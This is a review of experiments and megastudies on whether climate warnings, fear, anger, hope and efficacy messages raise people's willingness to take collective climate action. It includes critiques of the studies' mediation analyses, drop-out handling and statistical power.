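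In the first experiment, people who imagined a bad future were 0.17 points more willing to act than people who did no task, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second, the difference was 0.61 points and clearly significant. However, people who spent six minutes writing about climate change as it is now were almost as willing to act (3.93) as those who imagined a bad future (3.96), so most of the increase did not depend on doing so.

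Fear could still explain the results of the second experiment, where the two most frightened groups were also the two most willing to act. But it can't explain the results of the first, where the most willing group had imagined a good future and was no more afraid than people who did no task. When both experiments are combined, with more weight given to the more precise result, willingness to act is about 0.35 points higher after imagining the bad future, and 0.34 points higher after imagining the good one, than after no task. Thinking and writing about climate change may make people slightly more willing to act, whichever future they picture.

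The published coefficients obscure some of this because they compare each group with the average of all the groups in the analysis, although the article describes them as comparisons with the control group. For example, in the first experiment, the difference between imagining a bad future and the control group was +0.17, but the article gives the overall effect as −0.01. The group that imagined a bad future and the group that wrote about the present differed in fear by only 0.18 points, which would make the increase in intentions through fear about 0.07 points, but the article reports 0.15.

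Two of the seven American studies in *Evaluating the usefulness of Protection Motivation Theory for predicting climate change mitigation* used similar tasks and found no effect on intentions. In one, with 641 people, some participants described their neighbourhood 30 years from now, after environmental problems had either worsened or been solved. This did not change how threatened they felt. In the other, with 432 people, participants looked at a picture such as a drought-stricken field and wrote about living there. Their sense of threat rose marginally.

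### Reading about 2040

Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Can you picture it?*, tested whether a frightening message works better when paired with a hopeful one. In October 2022, they randomly assigned 382 American adults to read one of four blog posts. "Our Dark Climate Future" described a hotter world in 2040 with more coastal flooding and more disease, because people had failed to work together. "Our Bright Climate Future" described a world that had outlawed burning fossil fuels and reformed farming. The third post contained the dark text followed by the bright one, and the fourth was about hand-washing.

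After reading, participants rated their fear, their hope, and how likely they were to take seven kinds of climate action in the next year, such as persuading others to act. The averages below use scales from 1 to 7 and are adjusted for political ideology.

| Blog post | Fear | Hope | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark future | 3.88 | 2.52 | 4.20 |
| Bright future | 2.07 | 3.99 | 3.78 |
| Dark, then bright | 3.21 | 3.09 | 3.68 |
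| Hand-washing | 1.63 | 3.55 | 3.65 |

The dark post more than doubled fear compared with the post about hand-washing. Intentions were also 0.55 points higher, but the overall test for differences between the four groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). On its own, the comparison between these two posts would have a p-value of about 0.02, but four groups allow six such comparisons, so one p-value this low is not very surprising. The result is a reason to repeat the experiment with more people. It also counts a little against the view that frightening messages discourage people, since intentions were highest in the most frightened group.

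Adding a description of a utopia in 2040 to the frightening text didn't help. People who read both were about as willing to act as people who read about hand-washing. This is some evidence against the advice that a frightening message needs a hopeful ending, but a utopia in 2040 offers a different kind of hope from an example of protesters who closed a coal plant, and it may have seemed unrealistic.

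Troy and colleagues nevertheless conclude that frightening messages can motivate climate action through fear. They estimate that, among people with average beliefs about efficacy, fear raised intentions by 0.57 points for the dark post and 0.47 points for the combined post. Yet people who read the combined post had intentions only 0.03 points higher than those of the hand-washing group.

### How a message can work "through fear" and still not work

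To estimate a message's indirect effect through fear, researchers multiply how much the message raised fear by how much more willing to act people are for each extra point of fear, among people who read the same message.

In a hypothetical experiment, 100 students read a warning about climate change and another 100 read about hand-washing. Half of each group were already worried about the climate, and worried students are both easier to frighten and more willing to protest. The warning raises the fear of everyone who reads it by two points but doesn't change their willingness to protest.

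| | Hand-washing: fear | Hand-washing: willingness | Warning: fear | Warning: willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already worried (50 in each group) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Not worried (50 in each group) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

The warning raised average fear by 2 points. Within each group, students who are 2 points more afraid are 1 point more willing, or 0.5 points per point of fear. The indirect effect through fear is 2 × 0.5 = +1 point. The total effect is zero, so the analysis also gives a direct effect of −1 point. A researcher could then write that the warning motivates people through fear while something else holds them back, although neither is true in this example.

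The error arises because the researcher randomly assigned the warning but could not randomly assign fear. The 2-point difference in fear is a real effect of the warning. The 0.5 only reflects that worried students were keener to begin with. Troy and colleagues controlled for political ideology but did not measure participants' prior views on climate change, so their estimates could contain the same error.

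The same averages could also arise if fear made the students 1 point more willing and a loss of hope made them 1 point less willing. Daysh and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, because imagining a bad future raised fear and lowered hope. If they are right, a warning that frightened people without making them less hopeful could make them more willing to act, but the existing warning would still bring no more people to the blockade.

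The total effect shows whether a message works, because it compares groups that differ only by chance and by what they read. Indirect effects are guesses about why the message works. Researchers could improve these guesses by asking participants about their worry a week before the experiment and then comparing people who started out equally worried.

In Troy and colleagues' study, the estimated indirect effect of the dark post through fear was 0.25 points among people with low collective efficacy and 0.90 among those with high collective efficacy. The estimates differ because the post frightened people with high efficacy more. The difference is therefore not good evidence for the extended parallel process model, which is about what people do once they are afraid.

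### Anger and authoritarian attitudes

Anger may be a better emotion to study than fear, since protesters often describe themselves as angry. In *The effects of communicating climate change threat*, Spaiser, Dunn and colleagues (2024) showed 570 people in the UK one of two short films in July 2021. One was a Greenpeace film in which residents of two Welsh coastal villages talk about living in places the authorities will abandon to the rising sea. The other showed a physics experiment on how greenhouse gases trap heat. Both films were about climate change, so the study tested the effect of the threat rather than of simply hearing about the subject.

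People who had watched the Greenpeace film were more likely to use words such as "scary" to describe their feelings about climate change. They were also angrier, averaging 72 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 64 in the other group. All participants then said whether they would do each of 12 things, from buying second-hand goods to campaigning for ambitious climate policies. The researchers used the answers to sort people into the committed (43%), the interested (49%) and the disengaged (8%).

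Spaiser and colleagues predicted that the threatening film would make people more willing to act, but they found no direct effect. They did find an indirect effect through anger, and they conclude that the film can mobilise people only to the extent that it angers them. The evidence for this indirect effect has the same weakness as the evidence for effects through fear, because people who already cared about the climate were probably both easier to anger and more willing to act.

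The abstract says that these findings do not apply to people with authoritarian predispositions, meaning those who value conformity and tradition more than independence and new experiences. The results are less clear-cut. Such people were less angry about climate change overall, but the film raised their anger too, and the increase was not significantly different from that of other participants. The film did slightly strengthen their authoritarian attitudes, which include support for harsher punishment of criminals, but it had no significant effect on these attitudes across the whole sample.

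This is weak support for the terror management prediction that threats make people defend their own group and its values. Spaiser and colleagues think authoritarian people suppress their anger at the government and redirect it at people who don't conform. They acknowledge that terror management theory could explain the result equally well, and that authoritarian people may just be more sceptical about climate change. Whichever explanation is right, a frightening campaign could make a small part of its audience more hostile to protesters.

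### Small changes in belief

In the seven American studies, messages designed to make people feel more threatened raised their sense of threat by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Messages designed to raise efficacy did so by the same amount. In a combined analysis of all 3,761 participants, none of the messages had a detectable effect on intentions (p = 0.745).

The threat messages would have had very little effect on intentions even if protection motivation theory is right. In the same data, people one standard deviation higher in perceived threat were about 0.37 standard deviations higher in intentions, other things equal. If that link is entirely causal, raising threat by 0.21 standard deviations should raise intentions by about 0.08 (0.21 × 0.37). An experiment would need roughly 2,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this, and the largest group had 1,206.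 As with the German experiments, we would expect to find no effect whether or not danger motivates people.

The few messages that seemed to change intentions did not do so reliably. In one study of 253 people, reading about scientists' accurate predictions on COVID-19 or the climate raised participants' sense of efficacy and their intentions. A second study tested the same articles on 358 people and found no significant change. In another study, White participants had weaker intentions after reading that climate change does the most harm to communities of colour, but a repeat with nearly twice as many people did not find this effect.

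In a study of 272 people, an article about air pollution clearing over two Indian cities during the COVID-19 lockdown also raised efficacy and intentions. The researchers did not repeat that study.

*Climate Catastrophe*, a study from Wellington, New Zealand, varied fear and efficacy separately. Participants read a very frightening or a less frightening message about the effects of climate change, with or without advice on effective action. The researcher expected the very frightening message with advice to best encourage collective action, such as protests and petitions, and the less frightening one with advice to best encourage private action, such as saving energy.

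The level of fear made no overall difference to collective or private action. The advice increased intentions to act collectively, but did not significantly increase intentions to act privately. This is some of the better evidence that a sense of efficacy can make people more willing to join in, and it fits the view that efficacy matters more than danger. But everyone read about harmful effects of climate change, so the experiment can't show what advice does without a warning, or whether a mild warning is better than none.

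### "Crisis" and "emergency"

Some activists hope that stronger words will convey the danger. In a 2021 experiment by researchers at Rutgers and the University of Michigan, participants saw tweets of news stories that used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reports that the tweets appeared to come from the Associated Press and that the stories were about harm, solutions or both. The choice of term had no effect on engagement, which Grist describes as people's emotions, their support for climate policy and their belief that action could make a difference. Whether a story was about harm or solutions mattered more.

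*Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* tested ten terms, including "global boiling" and "carbon pollution", on 6,132 people. Its first experiment covered 63 countries and its second took place in the United States. About 74% of participants in the first and 57% in the second were willing to take climate action, whichever term they read.

A large effect would have been hard to miss with this many participants. But a new label gives people no new information about the danger, so someone who has read "climate emergency" in headlines for years has no reason to think humanity is in more danger after reading it again. These experiments are good evidence that changing the label won't bring many more people to protests, but very weak evidence about what people would do if they became convinced that human survival was at stake. Grist reports that in one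 study, "climate emergency" also made news organisations seem slightly less trustworthy.

### Letters, donations and cooperation

Most of these experiments asked people what they intended to do, but *Code red for humanity or time for broad collective action?* (2022) describes one that recorded what they did. Its 308 participants were supporters of Canadian environmental organisations, surveyed in late 2021. One group read that the United Nations had sounded a "code red for humanity" and that greenhouse gas emissions were putting billions of people at immediate risk. Another read that the pandemic had shown how strong society is when people work together, and that it was time for bold collective action on climate. A control group read neither message.

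Everyone could then send a prepared letter to their member of parliament. Which message people read made no difference to whether they said they would like to send it, but 46% of those who read the warning sent it, compared with 59% of those who read the positive message.

The result is less certain than it looks. If the two groups had about 100 people each, a difference of 13 percentage points would have a p-value of about 0.06. The published result is significant in a model that controls for worry, hope and other emotions, but the messages changed worry and hope, so the model does not estimate their total effect. The study also reports that the warning reduced the odds of sending a letter by 54%, but its coefficient implies a 46% reduction.

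The choice of letter may have favoured the positive message, because the letter demanded "a green and just recovery from COVID-19" and only the positive message mentioned the pandemic. The main analysis also left out the control group, so it can't show whether the warning discouraged people or the positive message encouraged them.

Greater worry was associated with sending the letter only among the most active and radical supporters, about a third of the sample. A warning may therefore work better at a meeting of committed activists than in a newsletter. Earlier experiments with real emails, described in the same study, also had conflicting results. Levine and Kline found in 2019 that positive emails led more people to sign a petition or join an organisation, while Michelson and DeMora found in five experiments published in 2021 that negative emails led more supporters of an environmental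 group to sign.

In an experiment with real money, Capezzone, Conzo and colleagues (2026, *We care, but delegate*) found that a warning can make people more generous without making them more cooperative. They showed Italian students a video about future natural disasters in Italy, a video about climate migration, or an unrelated video. The students could then give some of their money to Greenpeace. Those who watched the disaster video gave about 0.24 standard deviations more than those who watched the unrelated one.

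The students also played a game in groups of four. Each player decided how much to pay into a common fund. If the fund fell short of a set target, the players had either a 10% or a 90% chance of losing money. A player could save money by paying nothing and hoping that the others would pay enough, much as a student can stay at home and hope that others will turn up to a blockade.

The disaster video did not increase contributions to the fund. In the high-risk version, it made players think people ought to contribute more, but not that they would. An earlier online experiment, in which a representative sample of Italians made hypothetical choices, had similar results. The disaster video increased concern about the environment and the share of money people assigned to an environmental project, but not contributions in the game.

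Capezzone and colleagues conclude that concerned people fail to cooperate because they fear others will free-ride. This is plausible, but the game can't fully test it. The researchers told the students exactly how likely a loss was, so a video about floods gave them no reason to think the game had become more dangerous. In a real campaign, a warning could change what people think is at stake. Even so, a warning that raises donations to Greenpeace may do little for a blockade of a coal plant, because joining a blockade requires trust in other people's courage and donating doesn't.

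Hearing that other people are already working on climate change can make donors give less. In *The Cost of Climate Action*, Wetherell and Josephson (2024) gave 367 American students neutral information about climate change. For some, this included a paragraph about Citizens' Climate Lobby, an activist group. Students also saw a picture of the group, either at a rally or at an information table. Each student then divided $30 between themselves and the group, and one in ten received the money they had kept.

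Students who read the extra paragraph gave an average of $13.38, compared with $15.17 among the rest. Wetherell and Josephson suspect that learning about an organised group made some students feel that their own money was less necessary. The paragraph may therefore have lowered participative efficacy, which the experiment did not measure. None of the messages was a warning, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of a sense of danger. But the result suggests that reassuring frightened people that capable activists are already dealing with the problem could lead them to give less.

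### Results by study

In the table, "no clear change" means that the difference was not statistically significant.

| Study | Message or task | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daysh and colleagues, first experiment | Imagining a bad future, compared with no task | Intentions | No clear change (+0.17) |
| Daysh and colleagues, second experiment | Imagining a bad future, compared with no task | Intentions | Up (+0.61) |
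| Daysh and colleagues, second experiment | Imagining a bad future, compared with writing about the present | Intentions | No clear change (+0.03) |
| Troy and colleagues | Dark future, compared with hand-washing | Intentions | No clear change (+0.55) |
| Troy and colleagues | Dark then bright future, compared with hand-washing | Intentions | No clear change (+0.03) |
| Spaiser and colleagues | Film about villages lost to the sea, compared with a science film | Anger; willingness to act | Anger up; no direct effect on willingness |
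| *Evaluating the usefulness of Protection Motivation Theory for predicting climate change mitigation* | Various messages about threat and efficacy | Intentions | No clear change overall |
| *Climate Catastrophe* | More frightening message, compared with a milder one | Intentions | No clear change |
| *Climate Catastrophe* | Advice on effective action, compared with none | Collective action intentions | Up |
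| 2021 news experiment, reported by Axios | "Crisis" or "emergency", compared with "climate change" | Engagement | No clear change |
| *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* | Ten different terms | Willingness to act | No clear change |
| *Code red for humanity or time for broad collective action?* | Warning, compared with a positive message | Letters sent | Down (46% compared with 59%), but borderline |
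| Capezzone and colleagues, student experiment | Disaster video, compared with an unrelated video | Real donations; cooperation | Donations up; no clear change in cooperation |
| Wetherell and Josephson | Information about an activist group, compared with none | Donations, paid out to one in ten | Down |

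## Large trials of many messages

Climate messages are hard to rank by comparing separate experiments, because the experiments differ in more than the message. In different experiments, Canadian environmentalists sent letters, American students divided $30, and other people rated their intentions from 1 to 7. If a warning does better in one experiment than a hopeful message does in another, the reason could be the message, the participants, the year or the outcome measured. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, note that researchers had tested rival theories of collective climate action only separately and on different kinds of action.

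A megastudy removes most of these differences by testing many messages in one large randomised experiment, with participants from the same population, a shared control group and the same questions for everyone. Readers also learn which messages failed, a result that researchers who test one message at a time may never publish.

The message that does best in a megastudy usually does so partly by luck, although researchers can correct for this. These studies also test particular texts, so a well-written hopeful message can beat a clumsy warning even if hope generally works no better than fear.

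### Sharing bad news and planting trees

The largest of these trials, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024), tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. It measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and effort on a dull number-checking task that funded the planting of real trees.

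One intervention, a gloomy message meant to provoke negative emotions, raised willingness to share information by about 12 percentage points, more than any other intervention. It must have had much smaller effects on beliefs and policy support, because other interventions had the largest effects on those outcomes, at only 2.3 and 2.6 points.

No intervention persuaded people to plant more trees, and several led them to plant fewer. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, note that some of the interventions that most increased one outcome, such as sharing, clearly reduced action, presumably including the gloomy message.

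Gloomy messages seem to encourage talk and discourage effort, but the drop in effort may be due to fatigue, since reading a message takes time and leaves people with less patience for checking numbers. In the American trial by Goldwert and colleagues, people were 8.8 percentage points less likely to take an action if it came eighth rather than first, and the decline was steeper for more demanding actions. Checking numbers alone at a computer is also very different from protesting, and someone who gives up on it after two pages might still go to a march with friends.

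### The American advocacy trial

Goldwert and colleagues tested 17 interventions on 31,324 US residents. They chose 16 from 60 submissions to an open call and added a letter-writing exercise that had done well in the 63-country trial. Most interventions took four or five minutes. The control group watched a video about tying knots.

Participants could then take several actions, presented in random order. Public advocacy meant signing up for a newsletter, sharing a video, and committing to talk about climate change and join demonstrations. Political advocacy meant signing a petition, writing to a representative and supporting candidates who would act on climate change. Financial advocacy meant dividing $10 between themselves and an environmental organisation and committing to leave a bank that funds fossil fuels. The researchers also asked about flying less and eating less red meat.

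Goldwert and Vlasceanu, in the supplement to the same article, describe each intervention. Three of them matter most here:

- The efficacy message told people that sharing videos, writing to officials, donating and marching all work, with examples of successful campaigns. It also asked them to remember or imagine making a friend through climate action, and told them that taking part would make them happier.
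- The threat message, "threat, injustice, and efficacy", showed extreme effects of climate change that fall hardest on children, the elderly and the poor, then told people that collective action and innovation could prevent this. Feinberg and Willer, who ran the 2011 experiments on dire warnings, wrote it with a colleague.
- The health message, "global health threat", described climate change as the biggest health threat of the century, with a video and quiz on heat deaths and disease. It ended with a call to action.

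The table shows how many points each message added on scales from 0 to 100, compared with the knot-tying video.

| Outcome | Efficacy message | Threat message | Health message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public advocacy | +10 | +6 | +5 |
| Political advocacy | +6 | +4 | +2 (n.s.) |
| Financial advocacy | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| Lifestyle changes | +5 | +1 (n.s.) | +5 |
| Commitment to march | +8 | +2 (n.s.) | +4 |

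(n.s. = not statistically significant. The health message's effect on financial advocacy also loses significance after a correction for the number of tests.)

The efficacy message increased public and political advocacy the most. Correcting for the tendency to overestimate the top-performing message reduced its estimated effect on public advocacy only from 9.7 to 9.5 points. An appeal to keep America's natural wonders pure and sacred did almost as well, and was the most effective message for financial advocacy among Republicans. That appeal also stressed danger, but to landscapes, with pictures of burning sequoias and polluted air.

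Commitment to march is the outcome closest to climate activism. The control group averaged 38 out of 100, and only four of the 17 interventions clearly raised this score: the efficacy message, the appeal to purity, the letter-writing exercise and the health message. The threat message narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061), but the difference between its effect and that of the health message could easily be due to chance. The efficacy message outperformed the health message by about three standard errors, so that difference is probably real.

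Neither warning reduced any of the outcomes in the table, which counts against the view that warnings put people off. But both also told people that action could help, and the trial had no warning without such reassurance. It therefore can't separate the effect of the danger from the effect of the reassurance, or show how people respond when they hear only about the danger.

### Why some of the effects are probably too large

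Of the 31,324 people who began the survey, only about 21,300 answered all the outcome questions. In the control group, 39% dropped out, compared with 26% in the group that saw the threat message. The control group's knot-tying video may have bored people.

The published standard errors imply that the researchers included everyone who began the survey when they counted letters and newsletter sign-ups, and treated those who left early as not having acted. If so, uneven drop-out matters, because a message that only kept more people in the survey would appear to increase the number of letters.

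In the published results, about 46% of the people assigned to the threat message wrote to their representative, compared with 41% of the control group. But more of the control group had left the study before they could be asked to write. Among people who reached the outcome questions, about 52% of each group wrote a letter.

The researchers also ran an analysis that controls for demographics. It covers only people who reached the end of the survey, where the demographic questions were. In this analysis, the efficacy message raised public advocacy by 7 points rather than 10, and political advocacy by 3 rather than 6. The threat message raised public advocacy by 4 points, and its effect on political advocacy fell to a non-significant 1 point. The health message had no detectable effect on political advocacy in either analysis.

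The results for marching avoid the counting problem because they include only people who answered the question. These results could still be too high if a warning led people who dislike hearing about climate change to quit before answering.

### What made the efficacy message work

The efficacy message had an advantage over the warnings. It told people that videos, letters, donations and marches work, and minutes later the researchers asked them to share a video, write a letter, donate and march. People who doubted that sharing or donating helps saw the word "Wrong!" Some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Goldwert and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best interventions drew attention to collective action, and suggest testing this separately.

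A follow-up experiment with 1,986 people tested which part of the message mattered. The part about efficacy raised willingness to march by only about 2 points on its own, and so did the part about friendship and happiness. Neither increase was significant. The two parts together raised willingness by 7 to 9 points.

This does not fit well with the idea that people will march once they believe marching works. The second part asked people to think about friends made through climate action, so it may have added a sense of belonging as well as the prospect of enjoyment. If so, the result fits the view that people need both ties to a group and confidence in what it can do. But the experiment did not measure identity, so this is only one possible explanation.

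### Imagining oneself in a bad future

The best large-scale evidence that danger itself can increase willingness to act comes from the trial by Sinclair and colleagues. They tested 17 interventions on 7,624 American adults and asked whether participants intended to do more of seven individual actions, such as driving less, and five collective ones, such as volunteering or donating.

In one exercise, people imagined themselves in a bad future that climate action could have prevented, and wrote about it. This raised people's intentions to act, both individually and collectively, more than any other intervention did. It also made them more afraid, angrier and more convinced that climate change is a risk. Imagining a fictional character in the same kind of future also raised intentions, but by less.

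Other participants did the same exercise with a good future that climate action had brought about. Their intentions did not clearly rise, whether they imagined themselves or someone else. Everyone in these groups thought and wrote about climate change, so that effort can't explain the difference. Earlier experiments by Daysh and colleagues had found that imagining a good future worked about as well as imagining a bad one. Sinclair and colleagues compared each group only with the control group, so it is less certain that the bad future worked better than the good one.

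The exercise combined severe danger with the idea that people can prevent it. Its results therefore fit the view that danger mobilises people who still think action can help, but they provide little evidence about people who think it is too late.

People who wrote about why climate news mattered to others they knew became the most willing to share news articles. Writing about why it mattered to themselves also made people more willing to share them, but neither task clearly made people more willing to act. As with the gloomy message in the 63-country trial, a message can get people to share information without making them want to do much else.

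Most interventions also convinced people that environmental actions have a larger impact if many people take them, a belief close to collective efficacy. But facts about the impact of each action, and about people's own carbon footprints, strengthened this belief without clearly raising intentions to act. People may accept that eating less meat would help if everyone did it, but still not want to eat less themselves.

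The trial has two weaknesses. Its main results concern intentions and beliefs rather than behaviour. Sinclair and colleagues also tested some interventions in a second wave of data collection but compared them with the original control group. Those comparisons lose part of the advantage of a megastudy, because something other than the message could have changed between the waves.

### Whether the effects last

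Goldwert and colleagues contacted participants again two weeks later and found no remaining effect of any message. This is weak evidence that the effects disappeared. Only about a quarter of participants replied, or roughly 457 in a typical group. If 7% to 53% of the original effect survived, as the researchers expected, they had only a 6% to 62% chance of detecting it, even for the strongest message.

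The analysis has another problem, which a larger sample would not solve. It appears to control for how much advocacy each person reported in the first survey. Suppose a message raises Jonas's score from 40 to 50, and he still scores 50 two weeks later. Comparing him with someone in the control group who scored 50 in both surveys would show no difference, even though all 10 points of the message's effect lasted.

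To measure how long the effects last, the researchers would need to compare the groups' second scores without this adjustment. Until someone does, we can't tell from this trial whether a five-minute message has any effect on people by the following weekend, let alone a month later, when a movement may want them at a blockade.

### Committing to march and marching

Goldwert and colleagues reported that 65% of people in the control group, who had just watched a video about knots, committed to attending climate marches. By contrast, the Pew Research Center found that only 21% of Americans had taken part in any of the climate activities it listed over a year, and attending a protest was just one of those activities.

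The gap only roughly measures how many people fail to follow through. Trial participants answered about the future, with no deadline, while Pew asked about the past year, and the two samples differ. But American behaviour would have to change enormously for 65% of people to attend a climate march.

The 65% probably includes many people who hardly committed. Participants answered on a scale from 0 ("definitely not") to 100 ("definitely yes"), and the control group averaged 38. Even if everyone else answered 0, the 65% would have averaged only about 58 (38 ÷ 0.65). The researchers may have counted anyone who moved the slider above 0.

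Other results from the trial suggest that these commitments involve little effort or risk. About 28% of people in the control group who answered the petition question reported signing it. Signing takes a minute and carries no risk of arrest, so someone who won't sign is unlikely to spend a day marching.

The donations were a better test, but a limited one, because the researchers carried out the choices of only 100 participants. Each person had roughly a 1 in 300 chance of having to give up the money they chose to donate. The efficacy message raised the average donation by about 70 cents out of $10, the threat message by about 50 cents and the health message by about 30 cents.

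A message that raises commitment to march by 4 points on this scale may therefore bring fewer than four more people out of every hundred to a march, and possibly none. None of the three trials counted how many people attended a demonstration.

### Messages about human extinction

The published descriptions of the 34 interventions in the two American trials do not mention human extinction. The intervention that came closest was the letter-writing exercise in the advocacy trial, where people told a child what they were doing to leave behind a "healthy, inhabitable planet". That phrase suggests the planet might become uninhabitable, but the exercise was mostly about the writer's own efforts.

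The warnings described dangers much smaller than human extinction. The health message included an article that attributed between 4.4 and 7 million deaths to fossil fuels from 2010 to 2050. Kemp and colleagues set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the deaths of a quarter of the world's population, which is nearly 300 times the higher figure and would still leave most of humanity alive. The threat message described hurricanes, droughts and heat waves. The 63-country trial used its gloomy message to test the effect of negative emotions, which many things short of extinction can provoke.

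These trials therefore support only the claim that warnings about severe but survivable harm, combined with some reassurance that action helps, can make people slightly more willing to act. They provide no direct evidence about warnings of existential risk in the strict sense. A warning about extinction could have a larger effect because the stakes are higher, or a smaller one because fewer people would believe it or because those who did might think nothing could be done.

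A future megastudy could test this with two messages that differ in only one sentence. One would warn that climate change could end humanity, and the other would warn that it could kill millions of people but that humanity would recover. Researchers would then ask all participants how likely they think extinction is, to check that the sentence changed this belief. Given how much answers about marching varied in the advocacy trial, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference. For a 2-point difference, they would need about 4,400 in each group, more than three times the number who answered the question about marching in that trial's control group.
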